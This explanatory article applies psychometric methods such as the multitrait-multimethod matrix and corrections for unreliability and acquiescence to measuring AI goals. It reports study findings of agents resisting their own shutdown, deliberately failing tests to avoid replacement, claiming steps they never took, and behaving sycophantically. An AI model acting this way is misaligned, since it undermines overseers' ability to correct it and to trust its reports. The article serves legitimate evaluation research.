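# Testing whether measures of AI goals disagree because of method error or because they measure several constructs

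## What disagreement among measures of a model's goals can mean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies now connect these models to tools that let them edit files, send messages and run code for people, and developers call a model used this way an agent. An agent's goals matter to the people who rely on it, because an agent that acts to keep itself running, or to please whoever is grading it, may do something other than the job its user gave it.

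Researchers cannot observe a model's goals directly, so they infer them from its answers to questions, its behavior in test scenarios, or the numbers inside its network. These sources can point to different goals. Psychologists long ago faced the same problem in measuring anxiety and intelligence. Psychometrics, the field of psychological measurement, has statistical tools for working out why two measures meant to capture the same thing disagree, and researchers have begun to apply those tools to language models.

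### Three goals and three methods

In a self-report, researchers ask the model about itself and score its replies. For example, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had 11 models rate how carefully they intended to play a card game, and then had them play it.

A behavioural measure puts the model in a situation and records what it does. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 142 scenarios in which a simulated human gives an agent a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to carry out its own shutdown. Other language models judged each episode, and fixed rules checked the log of tool calls for the necessary step. Across 15 models, the share of episodes with self-preservation ranged from 4% to 64%.

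Researchers disagree about where self-report ends and behaviour begins. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about a general principle, then gave them a concrete case with two options. They treated the choice as a revealed preference, which is economists' term for a preference inferred from what someone chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the cases were hypothetical and nothing followed from the choice. In their own study, 20 models had to carry out whichever task they picked. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, also work with choices. In their test, a model judges the same software upgrade twice, once as the old model and once as its successor, and a verdict that changes with the role is a sign of bias.

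An internal readout uses the activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. Researchers usually train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some property from those numbers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a grid towards a goal square, and their probes recovered the rough position of the goal and several of the planned moves. They looked inside the model because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and because an agent with a hidden goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. But a readout can itself depend on behaviour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a probe trained on the model's own choices between pairs of options.

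Suppose a team studies many models and three goals: self-preservation, seeking approval and completing the task. Following Zhang and colleagues, the team defines self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The team measures each goal by all three methods, so every model receives nine scores.

| Goal | Questionnaire | Behavioural scenario | Activation readout |
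|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Agreement with "I want to keep running" | Share of episodes in which the agent stalls or blocks its own shutdown | Probe score for avoiding shutdown |
| Seeking approval | Agreement with "I want users to be pleased with me" | Share of answers that give way to a user's mistaken view | Probe score for pleasing the user |
| Completing the task | Agreement with "I finish what I start" | Share of tasks the agent continues when it has an easy way out | Probe score for reaching the assigned result |

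### What a score contains

Each of these goals is a construct, an unobserved property that researchers postulate to explain scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The definition can be applied to models without assuming that a model wants things as a person does. One can still doubt the construct itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that different attributions of belief and goal can predict the same behavior, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

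Psychologists call a construct a trait when the subjects they measure differ on it. They call each observed score, such as the questionnaire score for self-preservation, an indicator. Researchers usually measure agreement between two indicators by their correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The correlation is 1 when models that score higher on one indicator score proportionately higher on the other, and 0 when the two indicators have no linear relation.

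Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test joins a trait to a method, and that both leave a mark on the result. Adding the part that is due to chance gives the basic equation:

observed score = trait + method effect + random error

Random error is variation that does not recur when researchers repeat the measurement. A method effect is recurring variation that comes from the way of measuring rather than from the trait. For example, some models may agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, which would make their scores too high for all three goals. Reliability is the share of a score's variance (its spread across the models) that is not random error. If an indicator has a reliability of .72, 72% of its variance is repeatable and comes from the trait and the method effect together.

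### Random error and the correction for it

If the questionnaire and the scenario scores for self-preservation correlate at only .30, the simplest explanation is that both measure the same goal and both are noisy. Language models' answers can vary a lot because the software that runs them normally picks each word partly at random. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking (gaming the grader) was asked about its goals. It answered in one sample that it aimed to take control, and in another it denied having any hidden goals. But self-reports can also be fairly steady. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), each model rated its motivation for every task twice, and ratings from two versions of the question correlated at .84 on average.

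If noise is the whole story, each measure should disagree with itself about as badly as it disagrees with the other one, and averaging over more samples should push the correlation towards 1. Researchers can also estimate the result of unlimited averaging with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

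Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of .50 and the scenario measure has a reliability of .72. The square root of their product (.36) is .60, and dividing the observed correlation of .30 by .60 gives a corrected correlation of .50. Random error therefore hid a good part of the agreement, but .50 is still far from 1. Random error alone could reduce a perfect correlation to .30 only if the product of the reliabilities were .09, for example if each measure had a reliability of about .30.

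Low reliability alone cannot explain some gaps between measures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a questionnaire with a reliability of at least .93. On a construct close to helpfulness, its scores correlated at .18 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. Even if the human ratings had a reliability of only .50, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be about .26.

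Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on the advice that correcting a correlation for unreliability tells researchers whether it is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated. That is true only if all the error is random. Reliability is estimated by comparing a measure with itself, and this comparison can't distinguish a bias that recurs at every repetition from a stable trait, so the formula doesn't correct for the bias. Errors that two measures share instead raise the observed correlation, and Schumacker notes that a corrected value above 1 is a sign of error that is not random.

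With language models, the answer also depends on what the researchers count as a repetition. If they sample the same prompt repeatedly, any effect of its wording recurs each time and so counts as reliable. If they reword the prompt each time, as Gu and colleagues did with ten paraphrases of every general question, the same effect becomes part of the random error. The two procedures can therefore give different reliabilities for the same questionnaire, and so different corrected correlations.

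### Three explanations that survive the correction

Two measures may disagree because of a **method effect**, in which both track the same goal but each adds its own distortion. Each method should then distort scores in a similar way across goals. For example, questionnaire scores for self-preservation should correlate with questionnaire scores for seeking approval even if the goals are unrelated, and changing the format should change the scores even if the goal stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that several of their models favoured an option because of its position in the prompt, so they estimated this bias for each model and removed it from the scores. *Mind the Gap* (2026) links the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences to the elicitation protocol, the exact way researchers ask the question.

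Measures can also agree because they share a method. The self-reports correlated at .18 with human ratings but at .53 with language models' ratings of the same samples. A likely reason is that language models produced both the self-reports and the second set of ratings, and share some notion of what a helpful answer looks like.

It is often hard to say what should count as distortion. Zhang and colleagues compared what agents said with what they did in 1,831 episodes of self-preservation, and the two matched in only 43% of them. In 35% the agent promised the required step but never took it, and in 9% it claimed a step it had not taken. In the remaining 13% it called the expected tool but altered what it submitted, for example by leaving something important out of a report. Scoring only the conversation would therefore give a different result from scoring only the tool log. One could equally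 call the conversation a bad measure of self-preservation or a good measure of something else, such as the wish to appear compliant.

Two measures of a model's goals may disagree because one word covers two constructs and each measure picks up a different one. If so, the two scores should respond to different causes and predict different things. Zhang and colleagues have evidence of such a split within behaviour. When they replaced the threat of permanent deletion with a milder restriction, episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of the total, while episodes in which agents cited the task stayed at 12%. Giving the agents less autonomy roughly halved the task-related episodes but did not change those in which agents cited their own fate.

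Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the agents' behaviour also changed. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes. This rose to 54% when the memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes, an increase that self-interest does not easily explain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, raises a similar doubt about a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues. The models in that study sometimes reasoned about their value to the organisation, and harmful action was presented as the only way to preserve the goal. In the running example, a behavioural score for self-preservation may therefore depend a good deal on the agent's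 goal of completing its task.

**One construct whose level changes with context.** Two sound measures can disagree because they were taken in different situations and the goal was stronger in one of them. If so, agreement should rise when both measures come from the same context, and a single method should give different scores when the context changes. In the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, requests to give up access or computing power drew self-preservation in 69% of episodes, much more often than requests to accept shutdown. A questionnaire about shutdown and a scenario about access could disagree for that reason alone. Gu and colleagues explain their results this way, saying that a concrete case invokes a different principle from the one the model endorsed in general terms.

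Kocielnik and colleagues varied whether models completed a questionnaire and a task in the same conversation. When they did, the models' stated intentions correlated at .47 with their sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others' opinions. In separate conversations, this correlation collapsed, and the sycophantic behaviour itself did not reproduce from one conversation to the next. The link between stated intentions and behaviour persisted for honesty and implicit bias. The sycophancy result fits a goal that depends on context, but in the shared conversation the model's earlier answers were still in view when it acted, and it may simply have stayed consistent with them.

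A single corrected correlation of .50 is compatible with all three explanations. Suppose the variance of the questionnaire score is .25 goal, .25 method effect and .50 random error, and that of the scenario score is .36 goal, .36 method effect and .28 random error. The reliabilities are .50 and .72, as before. If the two method effects are unrelated, the observed correlation is √(.25 × .36), or .30. Suppose instead that there are no method effects and the two measures track separate constructs that correlate at .50. With the same reliabilities, random error multiplies that correlation by √(.50 × .72), or .60, so the observed correlation is again .30. The calculation is the same for one construct whose levels in two contexts correlate at .50.

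Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests correlate less than expected, the researcher cannot know whether the problem is in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. One possibility Campbell and Fiske listed is that the trait "is not a functional unity", so each test elicits a tendency specific to that test. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods at once, which is why the running example has nine scores rather than two.

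### Two meanings of "not unitary"

People who conclude from such disagreements that a model's goals are not unitary may mean that models differ from one another on several dimensions, so that a model's rank on self-preservation is a poor predictor of its rank on seeking approval. They may instead mean that a single model pursues different goals in different contexts.

Whether models differ from one another along several dimensions is a separate question from whether any one model switches goals between situations. Suppose fifteen models each have their own mixture of goals, which stays the same in every situation. Describing the differences among them could take several dimensions, even though each model is consistent. Now suppose there are fifteen copies of a single model that protects itself when someone threatens to delete it and flatters users when they are upset. Each copy switches goals,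 but the copies don't differ from one another, so there is no variation among them to correlate.

Real models show some of both patterns. Zhang and colleagues' ranking of the 15 models was similar in two separate sets of scenarios, with a rank correlation of .74, so the differences between models were fairly stable. The effect of context varied by model. Replacing deletion with restriction reduced the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the required outcome by 39 percentage points in Claude Haiku 5.5, but barely changed it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

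The published correlations also compare different things, so the two claims need different data. The correlation of .18 between self-report and human ratings was calculated across 25 models, with one pair of scores for each. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated correlations within each model, across about 54 combinations of settings and prompts. The correlations between self-report and behaviour in a shared conversation ranged from .75 in Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even the direction of the relation depended on the model.

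## The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The nine scores in the running example have 36 pairwise correlations and nine reliabilities, one for each score. Campbell and Fiske called a grid of these 45 numbers the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

The rest of the matrix shows how the two methods measure other goals, which a single correlation between two measures of self-preservation cannot show.

### Four kinds of cell

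The table below gives invented results for the questionnaire (Q) and the behavioural scenarios (S). It omits the activation readouts, which would add more cells but no new kinds of cell.

| | Q: self-preservation | Q: approval | Q: task | S: self-preservation | S: approval | S: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: self-preservation | (.72) | | | | | |
| Q: approval | .43 | (.72) | | | | |
| Q: task | .43 | .43 | (.72) | | | |
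| S: self-preservation | **.36** | .07 | .07 | (.72) | | |
| S: approval | .07 | **.36** | .07 | .43 | (.72) | |
| S: task | .07 | .07 | **.36** | .43 | .43 | (.72) |

The values in brackets are the reliabilities, and they form the reliability diagonal.

The bold values are correlations between two methods meant to measure the same goal. Campbell and Fiske called this line of cells the validity diagonal. In the example, models that score high on self-preservation in the questionnaire also tend to score high on it in the scenarios, but the correlation is modest.

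The correlations between different goals measured by the same method are below each run of reliabilities, and here they are all .43. A method that distorts every goal's score in the same direction will raise these correlations.

The remaining cells, all .07, serve as a baseline because they pair scores that share neither a goal nor a method. Once the readouts are included, 18 of the 36 correlations are of this kind. Papers often use Campbell and Fiske's terms "heterotrait-monomethod" for different traits measured by one method and "heterotrait-heteromethod" for different traits measured by different methods.

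Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as regions of a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Asking a model the same question in new words is therefore close to a test of reliability, so good agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that either measures the goal.

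### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading the matrix:

1. Correlations between different methods for the same trait should be reliably above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these correlations should be higher than the baseline values in its row and column, which pair one of the two scores with a different trait measured by a different method.
3. A score should correlate more strongly with the same trait measured another way than with different traits measured the same way.
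4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use. If self-preservation goes with completing the task more than with seeking approval in the questionnaire, it should also do so in the scenarios.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same trait. The other three concern discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different traits don't agree so closely that they are measuring the same thing.

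In the invented matrix, the two measures of self-preservation correlate at .36, well above the baseline of .07. But the questionnaire score for self-preservation correlates at .43 with the questionnaire score for seeking approval, so it fails the comparison within its own method. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was probably typical of research on differences between people. The criterion about patterns can't be checked here, because all three goals are equally related.

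The criteria work best when the methods are independent. If some shared habit adds .18 to every correlation between the questionnaire and the scenarios, the correlation for the same goal rises from .36 to .54, which looks like much better validity. But the baseline also rises, from .07 to .25, so the gap stays at .29. Campbell and Fiske therefore advised judging a validity value against neighbouring correlations rather than by its absolute size.

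Independent measurements are hard to get from a language model, because anything earlier in a conversation can affect what comes later. Even so, measures taken in the same conversation can disagree. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models a questionnaire about the specific behaviour that would later be tested and another about the Big Five, the most widely used set of broad personality traits. Within one conversation, the specific questionnaire correlated with behaviour at about .40, excluding a test of implicit bias. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07 on the same tasks.

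### Why one trait or one method is not enough

Campbell and Fiske found few full matrices in the literature. More often, researchers had published a fragment.

A common partial matrix has one trait and two methods, which gives a validity value but no baseline to compare it with. A correlation of .36 between two measures of self-preservation is encouraging if measures of different goals correlate at .07. If those also correlate at .36, whatever the two methods share isn't specific to self-preservation.

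The other common partial matrix has several traits and a single method. If questionnaire scores for self-preservation and seeking approval correlate at .43, models with one goal may tend to have the other, or some models may agree with more statements whatever the statements say. Researchers can't tell which is true by adding questions in the same format.

A design that mixes methods can be worse than either fragment. Suppose a team predicts that self-preservation is related to approval seeking but not to task completion. It measures self-preservation and approval seeking by questionnaire, and task completion by scenario. In the invented matrix, self-preservation would correlate .43 with approval seeking and .07 with task completion, so the team would conclude that its prediction was right. But all three goals are equally related in that example, and the correlations differ only because self-preservation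 and approval seeking were measured by the same method.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report a case in which part of the matrix would have been misleading on its own. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and the scores correlated much as they do in people. Sexism and racism correlated at .47, respect for authority and benevolent sexism (a patronising view of women as pure and in need of protection) at .43, and concern for fairness and hostile sexism at −.37. The researchers counted this as convergent validity because theory predicts those relations. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, though, these are correlations between different traits measured by one method, and a tendency to give socially acceptable answers could produce all three.

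The same models also wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Across the constructs, questionnaire scores had negative or weak positive correlations with this behaviour, even though the questionnaires looked trustworthy on their own. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so the models that behaved worst tended to have the best questionnaire scores.

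### Examples from psychology

Kelley and Krey published one of the earliest such matrices in 1934. They measured schoolchildren's traits with other pupils' judgments and a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske reprinted the results for the four traits with the best validity, which were courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive.

| Cells | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Same trait, pupils' ratings and association test | .10 to .16 |
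| Different traits, pupils' ratings and association test | .01 to .16 |
| Different traits, both by pupils' ratings | .63 to .78 |
| Different traits, both by association test | .18 to .37 |

The pupils' ratings had reliabilities of .74 to .89, so a child's courtesy rating predicted the same child's school drive rating almost as well as it predicted itself. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person affects every judgment about them. The ratings and the association test barely agreed even on the same trait, and school drive was the only trait for which the agreement was higher than every baseline value in its row and column.

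The association test was noisy, with reliabilities of .28 to .42, but noise doesn't explain the low validity values. Correcting the four values for unreliability raises them only to between .18 and .28.

Burwen and Campbell (1957) studied the attitudes of 57 people towards their father, their boss and their peers. In interviews, attitudes towards father and boss correlated at .64. On its own, this correlation seems to support an idea popular at the time, that people have a general attitude towards authority which they direct first at their father and later at their boss.

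The researchers also used a checklist of descriptive traits, and its results did not support the idea of a general attitude to authority. Attitudes to the father correlated at .40 between the interview and the checklist, and attitudes to peers at .23. For attitudes to the boss the correlation was −.10, so the study had no valid measure of them. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, attitudes to the father and the boss correlated at .19 or .08, depending on which came from the interview. Within the interviews, attitudes to peers, who have no authority, correlated at .65 with attitudes to the father and .76 with attitudes to the boss, so whatever the interview scores had in common was not specific to authority.

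The correlation of .40 for the father is stronger than it looks, because the checklist score for the father had a reliability of only .24. No measure could be expected to correlate with that score above about .49 (the square root of .24), and .40 is most of the way to that limit. With a sample of 57, however, chance could have affected the correlation considerably.

Behavioural measures are also subject to method effects. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1937 study in which Anderson measured rats' drives with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger and thirst scores from the wheel correlated at .87, close to their retest correlations of .83 and .92, while hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated at .48. Scores from a set of agent scenarios built on one template could likewise depend more on the template than on the goal each scenario is meant to test.

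The best matrix Campbell and Fiske could find came from ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits. The trainees rated themselves, and three teammates who had lived with them for six days also rated them. For the four most valid traits, which included assertiveness and talkativeness, self-ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at .31 to .46. Campbell and Fiske considered this data typical of the best personality ratings of the time. A sound measure of a model's goal might therefore correlate well below 1 with an independent measure of the same goal.

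### Three stories behind the numbers

The invented matrix is based on the assumption that every score depends on its goal and its method, each with a loading of .6. A loading measures how strongly a score depends on an underlying variable. When the variables are standardised, the square of the loading is the share of the score's variance that the underlying variable explains. Goal and method therefore explain .36 each, which gives a reliability of .72 and leaves .28 for random error. The goals are also assumed to correlate at .2 with one another, and the methods to be unrelated to each other and to the goals.

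The correlation between any two scores is then:

correlation = .36 × (correlation between their goals) + .36 × (correlation between their methods)

- For the same goal measured by different methods, this is .36 × 1 + .36 × 0 = .36.
- For different goals measured by the same method, it is .36 × .2 + .36 × 1 = .43.
- For different goals measured by different methods, it is .36 × .2 + .36 × 0 = .07.

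This first story is the one with method effects.

Suppose instead that the questionnaire and the scenarios measure different constructs under the name of self-preservation, and that these constructs correlate at .2, as any two goals do. With all other assumptions the same, the correlation between the two measures of self-preservation falls from .36 to .07, and no other cell changes.

The third story again has a single set of goals but no method effects, so each score contains only its goal (with a loading of .6) and random error. The two measures of self-preservation again correlate at .36, but the reliabilities drop to .36 and the correlations within each method drop to .07.

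| Cells | Same goals, with method effects | Separate constructs, with method effects | Same goals, with random error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | .72 | .72 | .36 |
| Same goal, different methods | .36 | .07 | .36 |
| Different goals, same method | .43 | .43 | .07 |
| Different goals, different methods | .07 | .07 | .07 |

A team that looked only at the correlation between its two measures of self-preservation would find .36 whether the measures had method effects or only random error. Correcting for attenuation would give 1 (.36 ÷ .36) with only random error, but .50 (.36 ÷ .72) with method effects. The team can distinguish the two cases by looking at the reliabilities and the correlations within each method.

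The matrix also helps with a case that the correction for attenuation left open, in which there are no method effects and the two measures track separate constructs that correlate at .50. With reliabilities of .72, the observed correlation between the measures is again .36 and the corrected value is again .50. Suppose that different goals correlate at .2 within a method and at .1 across methods. Multiplying the .2 by the reliability gives an observed correlation of .14 within a method, far below the .43 that method effects produce. This comparison separates the two explanations only if the constructs that one method measures are not closely related. If they correlate at .6, the observed correlation within a method is again .43, and researchers need other evidence to tell a method effect from a second set of constructs.

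The matrix also cannot separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the method if a team always gives the questionnaire in a calm chat and always runs the scenarios with high stakes.

The story with method effects also shows that a measure can fail the comparison within its own method and still reflect the goal substantially. With goal loadings of .6 and goals that correlate at .2, scores pass only if their method loadings are below about .54. Failing the comparison means that the method strongly influences the scores. How far the validity values rise above the baseline indicates whether the goal influences them too.

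### Twenty-five models

A multitrait-multimethod matrix does not show some disagreements between measures because it is built from correlations, which stay the same if every model understates a trait by the same amount. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares what 25 models say about themselves with what they choose in scenarios built from the same statements. Although all the models placed themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, most of them acted impulsively more than half the time. The correlation between the two measures would have been perfect if every model had been off by the same margin, but self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios.

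*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports that questionnaire scores and behaviour differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The behavioural profiles correlated at .93 between halves of the test, so noise in the behavioural scores is unlikely to explain the gap. The average gap doesn't show whether the models' ranking also differed between the two methods.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, contains many of the cells that a full matrix needs. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about language model behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. For 240 items, the models rated their agreement with a direct statement. The other 60 described a situation with four possible responses.

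Contreras then used factor analysis on the direct statements to find groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. The analysis produced five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These are habits of conduct and style, and results for a goal such as self-preservation may differ.

Contreras sampled behaviour by sending each model 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 responses in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on five statements, one for each factor. Three language models rated all 2,500 on the same statements, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. Contreras also computed simple text measures, such as word count.

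| Construct | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
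| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

The first three columns of numbers are validity values, which are correlations between two methods' measurements of the same construct. The average correlation is .09 between self-reports and human ratings, and .51 between human ratings and model judges. The human ratings therefore contain real information about differences between models that the self-reports mostly don't capture.

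Random error explains little of this disagreement for four of the five constructs. The self-reports were stable, with correlations of at least .965 between the two halves of the 30 runs. The human ratings were much noisier, but correcting for the unreliability of both measures still leaves the four correlations between −.18 and .26.

Guardedness is the clearest case of self-reports failing to match human ratings, because people rated it more reliably than any other construct. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but human raters placed it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as one of the most guarded models.

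The verbosity results look more like what random error alone would produce. The observed correlation of .40 is 71% of the highest value that the reliabilities allow. Even so, models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer answers (a correlation of .12). They were somewhat more likely to offer further help that the user hadn't asked for (.35), so the questionnaire may measure unrequested extras rather than length. These figures are rough because there were only 25 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the .40 correlation runs from −.18 to .70.

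The agreement of .51 between people and model judges may also partly reflect shared method. Both groups read the models' responses and rated them on the same statements, so this comparison is closer to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's scale than the comparison between self-report and human ratings. But the two groups used the text differently. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with response word count, while the people's ratings correlated at .44.

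Different constructs correlated strongly within the self-reports. The correlation was −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, −.64 between deference and guardedness, and .43 between responsiveness and deference. All three are larger in absolute value than any correlation between self-reports and human ratings of the same construct.

One possible reason is a general tendency to agree with items. A model scores high on responsiveness or deference by disagreeing with the items, and high on guardedness, boldness or verbosity by agreeing with them, so this tendency would produce the signs of those three correlations. However, Contreras found only small gaps between forward-worded and reverse-worded items, and real relations between the constructs could produce the same signs.

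Contreras reports correlations between self-report and human ratings only for matching constructs, so the baseline correlations between different constructs are missing for that pair of methods. The paper includes a grid labeled a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares the five factors with Big Five scores. Both sets of scores come from questionnaires with the same five-point format, so the grid effectively has only one method for the purpose of testing method effects. Its largest correlation was .53, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

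The 60 situation items offer a better test of the questionnaire as a method. They covered the same 12 themes as the direct statements, and the same models answered both in the same minimal format. The correlation between the two kinds of item averaged −.07 across the themes. A model's standing on a theme such as hedging depended on whether the item presented a general statement or a concrete choice. "Questionnaire" may therefore be too broad a label for one method, and a team that wants to measure models' goals would do better to treat the two kinds of item as separate methods.

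### A test for one common factor

On responsiveness, a construct close to helpfulness, self-report agreed better with the model judges than with people. Contreras asked whether a single underlying quality could produce all three correlations in the responsiveness row of the table.

Suppose one factor drives the self-report, the judges' ratings and the human ratings, with non-negative loadings *a*, *b* and *c*, and the scores have nothing else in common. The correlation is then *ab* between self-report and judges' ratings, *bc* between judges' ratings and human ratings, and *ac* between self-report and human ratings. The product of the first two is *ac* × *b*². Since *b*² cannot exceed 1, the correlation between self-report and human ratings must be at least as large as this product.

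For responsiveness, the observed correlation is .18, which is .14 below the minimum of about .32 given by the product. If this shortfall is real, self-reports and judges share something that human ratings lack. But the confidence interval for the difference includes zero (−.36 to .07), so the data from 25 models could not rule out a single factor.

In a separate test, self-report was closer to the judges than to people (*p* = .04), but that result would not be significant after correcting for testing five constructs. An earlier version of the analysis had rejected the single factor. Contreras then found that some items had been scored in the wrong direction, and with the corrected scores the analysis no longer rejected it.

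### Adding an internal measure

Contreras's study has no internal measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared self-reports with activation probes for four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each. At every turn, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9. They took probe scores from the model's last response before the question and again as it began to answer.

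The study measures states, not goals, and its correlations are across turns of conversation within each model, not across models. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons still apply because the study has several traits and two methods.

Before the question, ratings and probe scores for the same state were almost unrelated. When a probe score rose by one standard deviation, the matching rating rose on average by only .02 to .11 standard deviations, depending on the state. At the start of the answer, the rating rose by .09 to .33 standard deviations.

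In the baseline comparison, each rating should be linked most closely to the probe for its own state. This was true in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and with four probes, chance alone would give 8. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the wellbeing rating was linked far more closely to the probe for interest (.77) than to the probe for wellbeing (.10). However, in a finer test based on the size of the differences, ratings were linked to their own probes slightly more closely than chance would predict.

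Correlations between different states also varied by method. Ratings of different states correlated at .23 on average, while probe scores correlated at −.10 before the question and .02 afterwards. If the states rose and fell together, the probe scores should have correlated too, so the extra correlation among the ratings more likely comes from the act of rating. Consistent with this, the models' ratings of themselves correlated with their ratings of the user at .27 to .38, almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person.

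Martorell and Bianchi used the models' behaviour to test whether the probes, rather than the ratings, were at fault. They pushed the activations along each probe's direction while the model wrote, and a separate model then judged which of two responses showed more of the state. The judge picked the expected response 63% to 97% of the time. The same intervention moved the models' ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases, so the ratings do depend on these activations. However, a probe read at the start of the answer may partly be measuring the rating itself, because the network is already computing the number it will give.

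The question also changed what it was meant to measure. When the model began its answer, the probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from those at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much. A team building a matrix of model goals would therefore do better to take its activation readouts in conversations that contain no questionnaire.

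## Response bias and other method errors in tests of language models

A multitrait-multimethod matrix can show that a method distorts scores, but not how. Each way of measuring goals has its own errors, and researchers must identify these errors before they can estimate or remove them.

### Agreement and the keying of items

Some people agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit that psychologists call acquiescence. It is one kind of response bias, a tendency to answer according to the format of the response rather than the content of the question. To detect it, questionnaire writers mix forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait being measured ("I want to keep running"), with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less ("I don't mind being switched off").

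Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this idea into an equation for the answer *x* that respondent *i* gives to item *j*:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait, *b* is the respondent's bias and *ε* is random error. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so it flips the effect of the trait but not that of the bias. Over many items the random error averages out, which leaves:

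- forward mean = *θ* + *b*
- reverse mean = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The estimate of the trait is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two means, and the estimate of the bias is half their sum minus the midpoint.

Suppose a model answers four items about self-preservation on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3.

| Item | Keying | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to keep running" | Forward | 5 |
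| "I would object to being replaced" | Forward | 4 |
| "I don't mind being switched off" | Reverse | 4 |
| "I would help to install my successor" | Reverse | 3 |

The forward mean is 4.5 and the reverse mean is 3.5. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.5 − 3.5) ÷ 2 = 3.5, and the bias estimate is (4.5 + 3.5) ÷ 2 − 3 = 1. A questionnaire with only the forward items would give this model a score of 4.5, which looks like a strong wish to survive. A questionnaire with only the reverse items would give it a score of 2.5 after flipping the scale (6 − 3.5), which is below the midpoint. Four items are too few for a reliable estimate. Meyer and colleagues had at least 24 forward and 24 reverse items for every personality trait.

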